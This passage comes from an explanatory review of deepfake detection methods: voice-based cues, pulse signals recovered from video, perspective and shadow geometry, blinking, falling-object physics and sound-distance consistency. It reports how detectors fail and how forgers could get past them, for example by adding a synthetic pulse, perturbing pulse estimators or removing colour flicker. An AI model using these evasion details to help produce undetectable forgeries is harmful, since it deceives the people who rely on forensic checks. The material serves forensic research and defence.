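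The fakes in their data had more jitter than the real voices, as people with speech disorders generally do, so a disorder would push a real voice towards a "fake" verdict. In Staněk and colleagues' classifier, some of the strongest weights count long breaths, fast speech and one measure of shimmer towards "fake", which could affect someone who is short of breath or simply talks fast. Poor recordings can also distort jitter and shimmer, so a hoarse caller on a bad line might be misjudged for both reasons. Neither group reports results for speakers with voice disorders, and the overall error rates don't show which speakers get the false alarms.

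Even for ordinary speakers, the error rates are too high for most uses. If one clip in a hundred were fake, Warren and colleagues' detector, at its balanced threshold, would raise about 32 false alarms for every fake it caught. They say it performed poorly because clips of two to five seconds contain too little prosody, and that longer recordings would help. Longer recordings probably would help, but the markers of Staněk and colleagues did little better with more than 14 seconds of audio.

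Comparing a recording with earlier ones of the same person would be fairer, because a naturally flat or hoarse voice would sound similar in both. This needs trustworthy earlier recordings, which a bank might have but a newsroom with an anonymous clip might not. It would also have to allow for changes in the voice from age or illness. VoiceTTA already trains synthesizers to match the speaker's own variation in pitch, one of the measurements such a comparison would use.

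## The heartbeat in a filmed face

A pulse looked like a clearer test than jitter or breathing, because every living person has one and a rendered face has no blood flow. *Remote photoplethysmography* (rPPG) recovers a pulse from ordinary video of skin. Medical researchers developed it to measure heart rate without touching the patient, and since 2019 several groups have used it to build deepfake detectors.

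### How a camera picks up a pulse

Each heartbeat pushes blood into the small vessels of the skin. Haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood, absorbs some of the light falling on the face, so the skin reflects slightly less when the vessels are full. The change is typically under 1% of a pixel's intensity, according to *Editing Physiological Signals in Videos Using Latent Representations* (Zhou, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2025), and is too small to see.

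A single pixel is too noisy to show such a small change, so the software finds the face and averages thousands of skin pixels in every frame. Averaging *N* pixels with independent noise divides the noise by √*N*, so averaging 7,200 pixels reduces it about 85-fold and leaves the pulse signal intact.

This gives three numbers per frame: the average red, green and blue. A standard method called CHROM combines them in a way that suppresses changes in lighting. It divides each colour by its average over time and computes

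*X* = 3*R* − 2*G* and *Y* = 1.5*R* + *G* − 1.5*B*.

The pulse signal is *X* − α*Y*, where α is the spread of *X* divided by the spread of *Y*. If a lamp brightens by 1%, all three colours rise by 1%, so *X* and *Y* both rise by 1%, α is 1, and the change cancels. Blood affects the colours unequally. If it lowered red by 0.2%, green by 0.6% and blue by 0.4%, for example, *X* would rise by 0.6% and *Y* would fall by 0.3%, so α would be 2 and the signal would move by 1.2%, twice as much as green alone. The software then reports the strongest rhythm between about 0.7 and 4 Hz (42 to 240 beats per minute) as the heart rate.

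Nothing in this arithmetic is specific to blood or skin, so CHROM will return a signal for a patch of wall. It also lets through any flicker that affects the three colours unequally.

Security researchers were already using rPPG to catch people who held up a photograph or wore a mask in front of a face-recognition camera. The argument for using it on deepfakes was that forgers would neglect the pulse because viewers can't see it, and that it would be missing whichever generator made the fake.

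### Two detectors built on the idea

*FakeCatcher* (Ciftci, Demir and Yin, 2019) compared the pulse to the special mark on a genuine banknote. The method extracted colour signals from the cheeks and the middle of the face and measured how well they agreed with each other and how consistent they stayed over time. Given a real video and a fake made from it, the method identified which was which 99.4% of the time. Judging one video alone was harder. A classifier using 126 hand-chosen measurements got 75% of short segments right. A neural network that received signals from 32 patches of the face reached 96% accuracy on whole videos from Face Forensics, a standard collection, and 91% on videos the researchers had gathered from the internet. When the network was trained on Face Forensics and tested on the internet videos, its accuracy was 68%.

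Ciftci and colleagues repeated the paired comparison on separate frequency bands, and the results suggest that the detector used something other than the heartbeat. The band from 1.05 to 3.04 Hz, which covers ordinary heart rates, gave 88.5% accuracy. The band from 4.68 to 15 Hz, which starts at the equivalent of 281 beats per minute, gave 94.9%. To preserve what they call "subtle generative noise", they kept all the frequencies and skipped some of the cleaning steps that heart-rate software uses. They didn't run the detector on whole frames, reasoning that the background contains no biological signal, but that test would have shown whether the detector needed one.

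*DeepFakesON-Phys* (Hernandez-Ortega, Tolosana and colleagues, 2020) started from a network already trained to estimate heart rate. The researchers froze the layers that extract features from the video and retrained only the final layers to separate real from fake. They trained a separate detector for each of two collections of face swaps, and the AUC was 0.999 on Celeb-DF v2 and 0.982 on the other. Because the frozen layers had learned to find a pulse, the researchers concluded that the detectors were using pulse-related features.

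Each score depends on one frame and its difference from the frame before. At 30 frames a second, that covers about 4% of a heartbeat at 72 beats a minute, too little to show a rhythm. Layers trained to detect tiny colour changes between neighbouring frames would respond to a generator's flicker just as well, so the detector's success doesn't show that it is measuring a pulse.

Both detectors learned to recognize suspicious signals from labelled fakes, so by the standard applied to the voice detectors, they are learned-artifact detectors with a physiological input. A purely physical test would check only whether the face has a plausible pulse.

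D'Amelio, Lanzarotti and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to check the premise in *On using rPPG signals for DeepFake detection*. They took eight uncompressed webcam videos that came with pulse sensor readings, swapped every face with every other, and saved a heavily compressed copy of each result. In the uncompressed videos, swapping weakened the pulse by about 2 decibels relative to the noise but did not remove it. In the compressed ones, the pulse was so faint that real and swapped videos did not differ significantly.

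They then trained a detector without the heart-rate frequencies, and again with only those frequencies. On uncompressed video, it did better without them. On compressed video, it generally did better with only them, perhaps because compression had smoothed away the swapping tool's other traces. The test covered only eight videos and one tool, so it can't settle much, and D'Amelio and colleagues note that other bodily rhythms, such as breathing, might have contributed. Still, the detector evidently wasn't relying on the heartbeat in uncompressed video, since it improved when those frequencies were removed.

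### A pulse that comes with the footage

A face swap starts from a real video of someone else, the *driver video*. It keeps the driver's body, movements and background and replaces the face. The swap can also carry over the driver's pulse.

In *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!*, Seibold and colleagues (2025) filmed twelve people in a studio with even lighting and a high-resolution camera. For some participants, they also recorded an electrocardiogram and readings from a pulse sensor on the skin. They used the footage to make 858 face swaps with a neural network trained separately for each pair of people, and another 32 with DeepFaceLive, an open-source tool that swaps faces in real time.

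To measure the pulse, they warped every frame onto a fixed map of the face, so that movement would not register as a colour change, and analysed ten seconds at a time. They measured two patches of background the same way and subtracted the result from the face signal to remove rhythms caused by the camera, lighting or compression. In one recording, the background had a rhythm of 150 beats a minute, which also appeared in the fakes made from that recording.

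The heart rate measured from genuine videos differed from the sensor readings by 1.80 beats a minute on average. For the fakes, the difference from the driver's sensor reading was 1.85 for the researchers' own network and 3.24 for DeepFaceLive. The heart rate in the fakes also followed the driver's over time, with a median correlation of 0.55 for the researchers' network and 0.89 for DeepFaceLive. The fakes' pulse was one to two decibels weaker relative to the noise.

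Nobody had tried to preserve the heartbeat. A swapped face has to match the lighting and skin tone of the driver video frame by frame, and the colour change from the driver's heartbeat is probably copied along with them. The heartbeat therefore comes from the driver, not the person whose face is shown, and producing it took no optimization against a detector.

The evidence is strongest for the studio footage. Seibold and colleagues also found plausible heart rates in most fakes in KoDF, a public collection of Korean deepfakes, but they had no sensor readings or record of which driver video each fake came from. On the older FaceForensics++ collection (FF++), correlations with the driver's pulse ranged from −0.23 to 0.91. Low image quality in FF++ makes the pulse hard to measure in both real and fake videos.

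They propose testing how blood moves through the face instead of whether the face has a pulse. Each heartbeat reaches different parts of the face at slightly different times and with different strengths, depending on the anatomy of the vessels. A swapped face might carry the driver's overall rhythm but have the wrong pattern. In a first experiment, they trained an image classifier on maps of the local pulse signal, and it reached an AUC of 0.874 on part of their own data. This result is preliminary, and the classifier again learned from labelled fakes. A physical version would instead compare the map with a model of facial circulation.

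### Fakes with no heartbeat to copy

*Talking-face* generators animate a single photograph to match a soundtrack, so there is no driver video from which the fake could inherit a heartbeat. If a pulse test works on any fakes, it should work on these, and Othmane Harraq and Tamer Aldwairi of Temple University built a detector, *PulseGuard* (2026), on that reasoning. Their later paper, *Pulse or Provenance?* (November 2026), examined what such detectors actually pick up.

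They used FF++ and Celeb-DF++, a collection of celebrity videos with fakes from 22 methods. They took only the first 160 frames of every video, so that the classifier couldn't use length to tell real videos from fakes. No person appeared in both the training and test videos. They extracted a colour signal from each video and trained a small neural network to classify it. They compared the simple CHROM signal with the output of RhythmFormer, a modern neural network built to recover a pulse.

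| Type of fake | CHROM, face | CHROM, background | CHROM, whole frame | CHROM, face, 0.7–4 Hz | CHROM, face, 4–12 Hz | RhythmFormer, face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking face, from one photo | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.943 | 0.992 | 0.869 |
| Face animated by another video | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.809 | 0.996 | 0.701 |
| Face swap | 0.888 | 0.720 | 0.860 | 0.547 | 0.798 | 0.509 |
| FF++ (only the face edited) | 0.694 | 0.537 | 0.623 | 0.500 | 0.637 | 0.549 |

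On talking faces, the crude colour signal beat the dedicated pulse extractor by a wide margin, the opposite of what would be expected if the useful information were a heartbeat. Patches of background, which have no pulse, worked as well as faces. For every type of fake, the band above the heart-rate range was more useful than the heart-rate range itself. Shuffling the frames reduced the CHROM signal to chance (AUC 0.521 on talking faces), so the information lay in how the colour changed from one frame to the next.

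The lower half of the table fits the findings of Seibold and colleagues. Face swaps keep real footage, and using the heart-rate band to detect them was barely better than guessing.

The heart-rate band did carry some information about talking faces, but much of it was also available without any skin. A second version of the experiment, written from scratch with a different classifier, had an AUC of 0.802 using that band from the face and 0.698 using it from the background. The background has no pulse, yet it gave about two-thirds of the face's improvement over guessing. It is unclear whether the rest reflects a missing pulse or something else about faces, such as how they move.

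### What the detector responds to

Harraq and Aldwairi also altered the extracted colour signals and measured the effect on the trained classifier. With unaltered signals, 2.0% of the talking-face fakes passed as real. After they removed everything above 8 Hz, 97% passed. Adding an artificial pulse as strong as the one in real videos, with no other change, let only 2.5% of the fakes pass, and doubling the pulse's strength raised that to 6.2%. Removing the heart-rate band from real videos made the classifier flag 3.7% of them as fake. Removing equally wide bands above that range made it flag 9.0% and 15.7%, so it depended less on the heartbeat than on frequencies too high to be a heart rate.

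Most of the effect came from a narrow band just below 12.5 Hz, the fastest change that a video with 25 frames a second can record, where a colour alternates from each frame to the next. The band held 26% of the signal's power in talking-face fakes and 1.4% in real videos. When the researchers raised real videos' power in this band alone to the fakes' level, the classifier labelled 99.8% of them fake.

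These changes altered the colour signals, not the videos, so they identify what the classifier uses but are not a finished attack. No one has yet shown that a filtered video would fool the classifier and still look right. But developers want steadier colour anyway. Celeb-DF's original face swaps came from a process designed to reduce flicker, and the CHROM detector's AUC on them was only 0.604.

To find where the flicker comes from, Harraq and Aldwairi regenerated 199 real videos, using each video as its own source. When two animation tools built the whole clip from its first frame, the CHROM detector distinguished copies from originals with AUCs of 0.767 to 0.931, depending on the tool and how much of the picture it generated. When one of the tools rebuilt each frame from that same frame, the AUC was 0.582, which is not clearly better than chance with so few clips. The researchers suggest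 a plausible but untested explanation, that animation tools make small colour errors in each frame and these errors are unrelated from one frame to the next.

The detector had also learned which collection a video came from. After training on the talking-face fakes and real videos of Celeb-DF++, it labelled 99.1% of the real videos in FF++ as fake, but only 1% of a set of real YouTube videos gathered in the same way as Celeb-DF's. In effect, it treated a video as fake if it did not resemble Celeb-DF's real footage. A detector built on CLIP, which does not use pulse signals, had the same problem and flagged 86% of the real FF++ videos.

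A detector justified by physiology can therefore be a learned-artifact detector in practice. It is meant to measure a heartbeat, but in tests it mostly measured colour flicker and the source of the video. The physical argument was that forgers can't easily produce a pulse, but this doesn't protect a detector that hardly uses the pulse. Forgers can remove colour flicker, an ordinary flaw, without making the forgery worse.

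### Controls that test the premise

Harraq and Aldwairi recommend six checks for any detector that relies on physiology:

- Run it on background patches and on whole frames, with no face detection.
- Shuffle the frames and see whether the performance disappears.
- Report performance inside and outside the heart-rate band separately.
- Take the same length of video from real and fake files, and re-encode both in the same way.
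- Score real videos from other sources, and check whether the same features can separate two collections of real videos.
- Keep every person in the test set out of the training set, including both people involved in a face swap.

The last check can change a result substantially. Harraq and Aldwairi trained a detector on a pulse signal and lip texture, holding out one type of fake at a time for testing. Its AUC was 0.929 when real test videos also appeared in training, but 0.634 when no person appeared in both sets. Weak detectors gain most from such leaks, probably because more of their performance comes from memorized videos. CLIP lost only about 0.05 in AUC from the same change, and it did not improve when pulse and lip features were added.

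Most of these controls would also suit other physical detectors. For example, testing Blue and colleagues' refitted voice detector on two sets of real recordings made in different rooms would have shown whether it was detecting features of the speaker's throat or of the room.

The study has limits, most of which are acknowledged in the paper. The test set had about 100 real videos of nine people. The 160-frame rule excluded 43% of the talking-face fakes, and the regeneration experiment had 32 to 34 test clips per class. The flicker in the regenerated clips was much weaker than in the talking-face fakes, so some of the flicker in those fakes may come from how generators write their output files. The classifiers imitate the design of published detectors but are not the same systems. The one published system that the researchers could run, DeepFakesON-Phys, had an AUC of 0.575 on talking faces,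 compared with 0.98 and above in its original tests. Most importantly, none of these videos came with pulse-sensor readings, so although the experiments show that the detectors don't mainly use a pulse, they don't show whether the fakes lack one.

### What manipulation does to a measured pulse

Yang, Ouzar and Boubchir (2026) had measured this two months earlier in *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues*. They took 198 real videos of 81 people from two collections with synchronized sensor readings, and made 594 face swaps and 594 *motion transfers*, in which a tool animates the person in a recording with movements from another video. They estimated the pulse with a neural network, kept only frequencies from 0.6 to 3.3 Hz, and compared the result with the sensor readings.

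| | Average heart-rate error (beats per minute) | Best correlation with the sensor's waveform |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 3.13 | 0.753 |
| Face swap | 5.70 | 0.672 |
| Motion transfer | 12.51 | 0.474 |

The filter removes fast flicker, so these figures describe the pulse itself. Manipulation damages the pulse moderately in a face swap and severely in a motion transfer. This is compatible with the finding by Seibold and colleagues that their face swaps preserved the pulse better. Seibold and colleagues used studio footage of 2448 by 2048 pixels, while Yang and colleagues used videos of 640 by 480, where even the real recordings gave larger errors.

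However, average damage to the pulse signal is weak evidence about a single video. Yang and colleagues tried to separate real from fake videos by how far the estimated pulse strayed from the sensor's waveform. This worked well for motion transfers (AUC 0.934) but less well for face swaps (AUC 0.655), where the best threshold was right 62% of the time. Even these results relied on comparison with the true heartbeat, which an examiner with an anonymous video does not have.

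Yang and colleagues also trained a detector that needs no sensor, and its AUC was 0.893 on face swaps and 0.953 on motion transfers. Its input was 96 internal features per frame from the heart-rate network rather than the pulse waveform, and those features may well respond to other colour changes. The researchers kept the people in training and test separate, but they report no runs on background patches or shuffled frames, so the gap between 0.655 and 0.893 has no clear explanation. The features may capture the pulse in more detail, or the kind of flicker that Harraq and Aldwairi found. Yang and colleagues call for tests on unseen generators and say their results do not yet establish robustness across collections.

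D'Amelio and colleagues found that compression left real videos with little more pulse than fakes, so a rule that rejects videos without a clear heartbeat would reject many genuine clips from social media. Accepting videos because they have a clear heartbeat would let through good face swaps, which can have one too.

### Adding a pulse on purpose

A forger who starts from a photograph can add the missing heartbeat. In 2019, Ciftci and colleagues described a possible "BioGAN", a generator trained to imitate biological signals, and wrote that it would eventually make their detector obsolete. They expected it to be hard to train, because training needs a gradient through the pulse measurement and their signal-processing steps didn't provide one.

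Zhou and colleagues have since trained a network through such a measurement. Their program changes the heart rate in a real video of a face to a requested value. During training, software estimates the pulse in the edited video, and a penalty grows as that pulse departs from a regular wave at the requested rate. A second penalty keeps the picture close to the original. The edits are nearly invisible, but the measured heart rate misses the request by 10 beats a minute on average. That accuracy is poor for a medical simulation but would hardly matter to a forger, since a test for a plausible pulse doesn't require a particular rate. Zhou and colleagues say they want to protect people's medical privacy and produce realistic videos with chosen vital signs, and they describe earlier programs, such as PulseEdit, that remove or replace a pulse for similar reasons.

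In *Heartian*, Fan, Echevarria and colleagues (2026) built animated head avatars whose skin changes colour with a supplied heartbeat. On avatars made from one collection, the best pulse software they tested recovered the heart rate from the finished video with an average error of 0.97 beats a minute. Yang and colleagues' software did worse on real people, though the footage was different.

Direct attacks on pulse measurement are older. In *Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection*, Speth, Vance and colleagues (2021) used white-box access to a neural pulse estimator to change each colour value in a video by at most 1 out of 255. The estimator then reported whatever heart rate they chose, almost without error. They also shone a faint, rhythmically changing light on a 3D-printed mask. The neural estimator's reading stayed within 2 beats a minute of the chosen rate throughout,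 and the attack worked nearly as well on a simpler colour formula. It also fooled CHROM, which it had not targeted, 75% of the time. The light was much less reliable on live faces, where CHROM mostly kept to the person's true heart rate.

These projects measured whether pulse software accepts an added heartbeat, but do not report testing one on a deepfake detector. Harraq and Aldwairi's results imply that an added pulse would do little against detectors that respond to flicker. It would work against a detector that measured the heartbeat, which is the kind the physical argument supports.

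Checking where the pulse appears might still catch a careless forger. In one version of their attack, Speth and colleagues added the same colour change to every pixel of a frame, so the background carried the same pulse as the face. Subtracting the background, as Seibold and colleagues do, should remove most of that pulse. Fan and colleagues' avatars confine the pulse to facial skin, so this check would not catch them. A map of how blood spreads through the face would be harder to fake, but no one appears to have tested whether such a map can detect an added pulse, and Seibold and colleagues already expect attackers to imitate the pattern.

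## Perspective, shadows and motion in generated images and video

An examiner can check the geometry of light in a single still image, partly with a ruler, whereas a pulse test needs skin, steady light and several seconds of video.

### Where lines have to meet

The test of DALL·E 2's kitchens assumed that the floor tiles and the counter share a vanishing point. To see why they should, take a camera 1.5 metres above a tiled floor, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. Measure X to the right, Y upwards and Z away from the camera, so that a floor point three metres ahead, at (0, −1.5, 3), appears at (0, −500) in the picture. Suppose the lines between the tiles run one metre to the right for every two metres forward. A point that starts at (X, Y, Z) and takes *t* such steps appears at

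*x* = 1000(X + *t*)/(Z + 2*t*), *y* = 1000Y/(Z + 2*t*).

As *t* grows, *x* approaches 500 and *y* approaches 0, whatever the starting point. Every line in that direction therefore heads for the vanishing point (500, 0), including the edge of a counter parallel to the tiles:

| Edge | A near point in the picture | A farther point |
|---|---|---|
| Tile line | (0, −500) | (200, −300) |
| Another tile line | (333, −500) | (400, −300) |
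| Counter edge, 1 metre above the floor | (−500, −250) | (0, −125) |

If a generator draws the far end of the counter edge 20 pixels too high, at (0, −105), the extended edge misses the vanishing point of the tiles by about 38 pixels. The examiner needs at least three lines to notice the error, because two lines nearly always cross somewhere.

Extending a line also magnifies the examiner's marking errors. If the examiner marks the far end of the counter 2 pixels off, the line moves by about 4 pixels at the vanishing point. If only the first 100 pixels of the edge were visible, the same error would move the line by 20 pixels and could look like a sign of forgery.

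A similar rule applies to shadows. A point on a shadow, the point that casts it and the light source lie on one straight line in the scene, so they also lie on one straight line in the picture. All such lines must meet at the image of the light. If the sun is in front of the same camera, in a direction that goes one metre right and two metres up for every four metres forward, its image falls at (250, 500). The top of a one-metre post might appear at (0, −100) with the tip of its shadow at (−167, −500), and the top of another at (333, −83) with its shadow tip at (375, −375). The lines joining each top to its shadow tip both pass through (250, 500).

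If the sun is behind the camera, the point where the lines meet moves to the lower half of the picture and the order of object and shadow reverses. The test assumes one dominant light. When a shadow is soft or rounded, the examiner often can't tell which point on the object cast which point on the shadow, so Farid marks a wedge of possible lines for each object and checks whether all the wedges overlap.

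For a flat mirror, the line from any point to its reflection is perpendicular to the glass. These lines are parallel, so they must also share a vanishing point in the picture.

The front of the eye acts as a small curved mirror, and a highlight appears where its surface faces halfway between the camera and the light. If the surface there is tilted 20° away from the camera, the light is 40° away from the camera, as seen from the eye. The directions from two eyes 6 centimetres apart to a lamp 2 metres away differ by less than 2°, so the highlights should nearly match. Lamps close to the face, eyelids and glasses can all make the highlights differ in real images. A forger can also pass the comparison by copying the highlight from one eye to the other, even if it doesn't match the lighting in the room.

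### DALL·E 2 in 2022

Besides kitchens, Farid tested shadows and reflections. He generated 25 pictures of three cubes on a sunny pavement, and in none of them did the shadows fit a single light. He also generated 25 pictures of a toy dinosaur and its reflection, and in 22 of them the reflection was obviously disconnected from the scene. Farid suggests that mirrors are rare in the training images. He also points out that people seldom notice perspective errors, so developers could add slight ones on purpose to make generated pictures easier to identify.

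A follow-up paper, *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (Farid, 2022), examined the direction of light. A matte ball is brightest where it faces the light, so its shading shows how much light arrives from each side. Farid summarized that shading in nine numbers per ball and compared 50 garden spheres from DALL·E 2 with 50 from photographs. The median values agreed fairly well (R² of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement), except that the DALL·E 2 spheres tended, unnaturally, to be lit from in front and behind at once.

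Farid then compared pairs of balls within ten generated pictures and found weaker agreement, with R² between 0.54 and 0.69. Measurement error may explain part of the drop, because medians over 50 pictures average out errors that remain in measurements of single balls. He reports no matching test on photographs containing several balls.

### Classifiers that receive only geometry

Marking lines by hand is slow, so Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, automated the tests with three classifiers. The classifiers received only information that other neural networks had extracted from the pixels, not the picture itself. One received outlines of objects and their shadows, another the straight line segments, and the third a *perspective field*, which gives each pixel's orientation relative to the horizon and vanishing points.

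Sarkar and colleagues trained a classifier on pixels, then tested mainly on images it couldn't reliably classify, so that ordinary generator traces wouldn't help the geometric classifiers. Where the pixel classifier was at chance (AUCs of 0.49 to 0.51), the best geometric classifier reached 0.80 to 0.84. The geometric classifiers' AUCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.97 across all the tests.

A classifier trained on geometric input may still learn something other than geometric errors. A perspective field also describes how the photographer held the camera, and many of the real outdoor pictures came from Berkeley Deep Drive, a collection of driving footage in which the camera sits at much the same height and angle. Sarkar and colleagues found that simple statistics of the lines, fields and shadows already separated real from generated images better than chance. However, the classifiers also did well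 on 1,000 recent photographs from social media and other online sources, and in selected examples heat maps showed them responding to places where the perspective or shadows were visibly wrong.

The classifiers were trained on images from one generator, Kandinsky 3, and detected images from DALL·E 3, Adobe Firefly, PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion XL, but not from DeepFloyd. Classifiers trained on DeepFloyd detected its images but generalized poorly to the other generators. If every generator broke the same rule in the same way, training on one should have been enough, so part of what these classifiers learned was probably specific to each generator. They are learned-artifact detectors with geometric inputs, much like the pulse detectors, which had physiological inputs.

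### What current image models get wrong

*ControlVP* includes examples of buildings generated by FLUX.1, PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion whose parallel outlines still converge at different points. This happens largely for the reason *Enhancing Diffusion Models with 3D Perspective Geometry Constraints* described in 2023. Most training objectives reward attractive pictures that match the prompt, and a picture can meet both criteria without correct perspective.

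In *Shedding Light*, Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026) took photographs of rooms that contained a real grey ball, lit by a flash from one of 24 directions. They masked the ball and had 16 image models, released over four years, paint a new one in its place. They then estimated the light's direction from the shading of the new ball.

The best model, FLUX.1 Fill, had a median error of 11.4°, and the worst, Stable Diffusion 3.5, had 34.8°. None of the models newer than FLUX.1 Fill (November 2024) beat it, including much larger ones from the same family. Model size made no difference to accuracy. Models tended to light the ball from the front. The typical median error was 11.5° when the real light came from the front and 41.9° when it came from above and behind.

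Earlier studies cited by Giroux and colleagues found that people begin to notice mismatched lighting only when the error reaches about 30° to 40°. Viewers therefore miss most of these mistakes, which may be why developers have not corrected them. The error has persisted through years of ordinary product improvement, which helps forensic tests.

But an examiner has no real ball for reference and can only compare objects in the same picture. Giroux and colleagues had each model paint two balls and measured how much the light direction changed between them. For 12 of the 16 models, the median change was within 5° of the true one, though these are signed differences, so large errors in opposite directions could cancel. If a model makes the same mistake on both balls, an examiner can't detect it by comparing them. The test should work better on a real photograph with one inserted object, where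 the surroundings show the true light.

*Fill My Mirror* (2026) describes physically consistent mirror reflections as an unsolved challenge for modern models. Existing tools fill mirrors with content that looks attractive but is geometrically wrong. The paper's method calculates much of the reflection by projecting the visible part of the scene into the mirror, and it needs no training.

### Rewarding good perspective

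Sarkar and colleagues speculated that correct geometry would require a new kind of generator, not just more data. Evidence from October 2026 suggests that training an existing generator differently may be enough. In *iADD*, Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a vanishing-point score. A program detects straight segments in each generated picture, groups them, and scores how well they converge on common vanishing points. The training uses reinforcement learning, so the line detector doesn't need to supply a gradient.

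The average score rose from 0.61 to 0.78, and a standard measure of image quality and variety rose slightly. On the prompts that the original model found hardest, 95% of pictures scored above a level that only the best quarter of the original model's pictures had reached. With two older training methods, 21% and 31% of pictures did so.

The prompts were scenes such as railway tracks and tunnels, where most lines share one obvious vanishing point, and the researchers evaluated the model with the same score they had trained it on. They wanted to produce better pictures and didn't test a forensic detector. But their score measures essentially what an automated vanishing-point detector would measure, and raising it did not reduce image quality.

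### Fakes that did not blink

Video allows tests that a still picture doesn't. Li, Chang and Lyu (2018), in *In Ictu Oculi*, noticed that people in early face swaps rarely blinked. A resting adult blinks about 17 times a minute, for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds each time. Li and colleagues estimated that a photograph taken at a random moment would catch a blink about 7.5% of the time, but people don't usually post pictures of themselves with their eyes shut. The face-swapping program had learned from posted pictures, so it had few examples of closed eyes.

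"In Ictu Oculi" describes a network that tells open eyes from closed ones in video, with a score of 0.99. The paper gives no comparable score for telling fake videos from real ones. It shows a fake with no blink in six seconds and calls that abnormal. At 17 blinks a minute, a six-second clip contains 1.7 blinks on average, and if blinks came at random, e<sup>−1.7</sup>, or 18%, of real six-second clips would contain none. For 30-second clips the figure is 0.02%. But people blink only about 4.5 times a minute while reading, and at that rate one real 30-second clip in ten would have no blink, so a missing blink is weaker evidence of fakery in a video of a politician reading a speech.

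A lack of blinking soon stopped being a reliable sign of a fake. A news story quoted by Schneier (2018) in *Detecting Fake Videos* reports that a few weeks after the draft went online, the team received anonymous emails with links to fakes that blinked more normally. In an article that year, Lyu explained that forgers could add blinks by including closed-eye pictures or video in the training data. In 2019 he wrote in The Conversation, in *Detecting deepfakes by looking closely reveals a way to protect against them*, that the latest deepfakes had adapted. The emails don't prove that anyone changed a program because of the paper, since training on video would have fixed the problem anyway. The early fakes lacked blinking because of a gap in their training data, not because it was hard to produce.

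### Teaching a video generator to drop things

Realistic gravity seems harder to generate than realistic blinking. A falling object covers a distance of *gt*²/2 in time *t*, so in the first half-second it falls 1.23 metres on Earth, 0.46 on Mars and 0.20 on the Moon. In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) found that most video generators produce falls closer to those on the Moon or Mars. A slow fall alone is weak evidence of forgery, because real footage may be in slow motion and rarely reveals an object's true size. The researchers also tested generated videos of two balls dropped from different heights. The balls should fall equally far in equal times at any playback speed, but in most models they didn't.

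They corrected both faults in one open model with a small add-on trained on 100 examples.

Li, Michel and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of training in more detail in *PISA Experiments*. They filmed 361 real drops of household objects and gave video generators the first frame of each. In many of the generated videos the object hung in the air, and in some it rose. The researchers then trained an open model, Open-Sora, in two stages, the first using 5,000 simulated videos of falling objects.

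In the second, they rewarded it for matching the simulation. Existing neural networks measured the falling object's outline, motion or depth in the generated video, and the reward increased as the measurement got closer to the simulated one. These networks are differentiable, so the gradient passed back through them into the generator. The table gives the average distance between the object's position in the generated frames and its true position (lower is better).

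| Model | Real drops | Simulated drops, unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Sora | 0.174 | 0.140 |
| Kling 1.5, the best commercial model on real drops | 0.155 | 0.132 |
| Open-Sora, original | 0.175 | 0.130 |
| Open-Sora after simulated examples | 0.076 | 0.028 |
| Open-Sora after examples and the motion reward | 0.067 | 0.022 |

The error on real drops fell by 62%, mostly because of the examples. The rewards mainly improved the quantities they measured. The motion reward made the paths more accurate, but on the simulated drops the object's outline overlapped less with the true one.

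The model did not learn a general law of falling. It had trained on objects 1 to 3 metres away, dropped from 0.5 to 1.5 metres. When the researchers extended the distance to 5 metres and the drop height to 2.5 metres, the error in landing time rose from 0.09 to 0.19 seconds. A forensic test could look for such errors in unusual scenes, although a forger could avoid them by keeping to scenes like those in the training data.

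The model also got the distribution of falling times wrong. A single picture doesn't show whether an object is small and near or large and far, so a range of falling times is possible. Li, Michel and colleagues generated 128 videos from each of 50 pictures, and the distribution was wrong in all 50 cases. Yet the individual falls they examined matched a physically possible height and distance. An examiner could therefore find this error only by comparing many videos made from the same picture.

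Physics training has since become routine. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey, treats physics rewards as a separate category. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) describes rewards based on Newton's laws, and in its examples objects follow smooth parabolas where the PISA rewards left jitter and drift. *PhysRVG* (2026) covers collisions, pendulums, free fall and rolling. It uses rigid objects because a video shows their positions directly and because their starting position and speed determine the rest of the path. These properties would also make rigid motion a good forensic test, so generators are easiest to train on the motions that detectors can most easily check.

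None of these projects tried to evade a detector, and none reports whether its videos would pass one.

### A voice that should fade with distance

*Physics-Aware Deepfake Detection via Distance-Speech Consistency* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a test that combines picture and sound. Sound intensity falls with the square of the distance, so when a speaker moves twice as far from the microphone, the direct sound drops to a quarter, or by 6 decibels. Phones and cameras hide this change by adjusting the recording volume automatically. The test therefore uses the ratio of speech to background noise and the ratio of sound arriving in the first 50 milliseconds to later echoes, because volume adjustment affects neither. Both ratios should fall by about 6 decibels when the distance doubles.

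Their detector uses the face in each frame to estimate the speaker's distance, separates speech from noise, and groups the sound measurements by distance. It then calculates how much the measurements vary within each group, and a small network trained on 300 labelled videos turns five such statistics into a score.

The videos came from Deepfake-Eval-2024 and from RealWorld, a collection of mostly static clips. The table also gives AUCs for two detectors that check whether lips match speech.

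| Test videos | Distance and speech | SpeechForensics (lips) | AuViRe (lips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 clips with a moving speaker | 0.745 | 0.510 | 0.552 |
| Deepfake-Eval-2024, 180 videos | 0.733 | 0.696 | 0.689 |
| RealWorld, 330 videos | 0.651 | 0.782 | 0.643 |

Averaging the distance detector's score with either lip detector's score beat that lip detector alone on both full collections, so the distance detector adds information. The lead on moving speakers comes from 40 clips that the researchers picked by hand. If half were fake, the 95% margin of error on 0.745 would be about ±0.15.

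The five statistics measure how scattered the sound is at a given distance, but they don't test the physical law that it weakens as the distance grows. A video in which the voice grew clearer as the speaker walked away could score just as well as a real one. Some of the statistics also reflect the researchers' expectation that synthetic speech is less varied, which has nothing to do with distance. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of removing several features, but never removed or shuffled the distances, so it's unclear how much distance contributes. The AUC of 0.651 on mostly static videos, where the distance hardly changes, suggests that something else helps.

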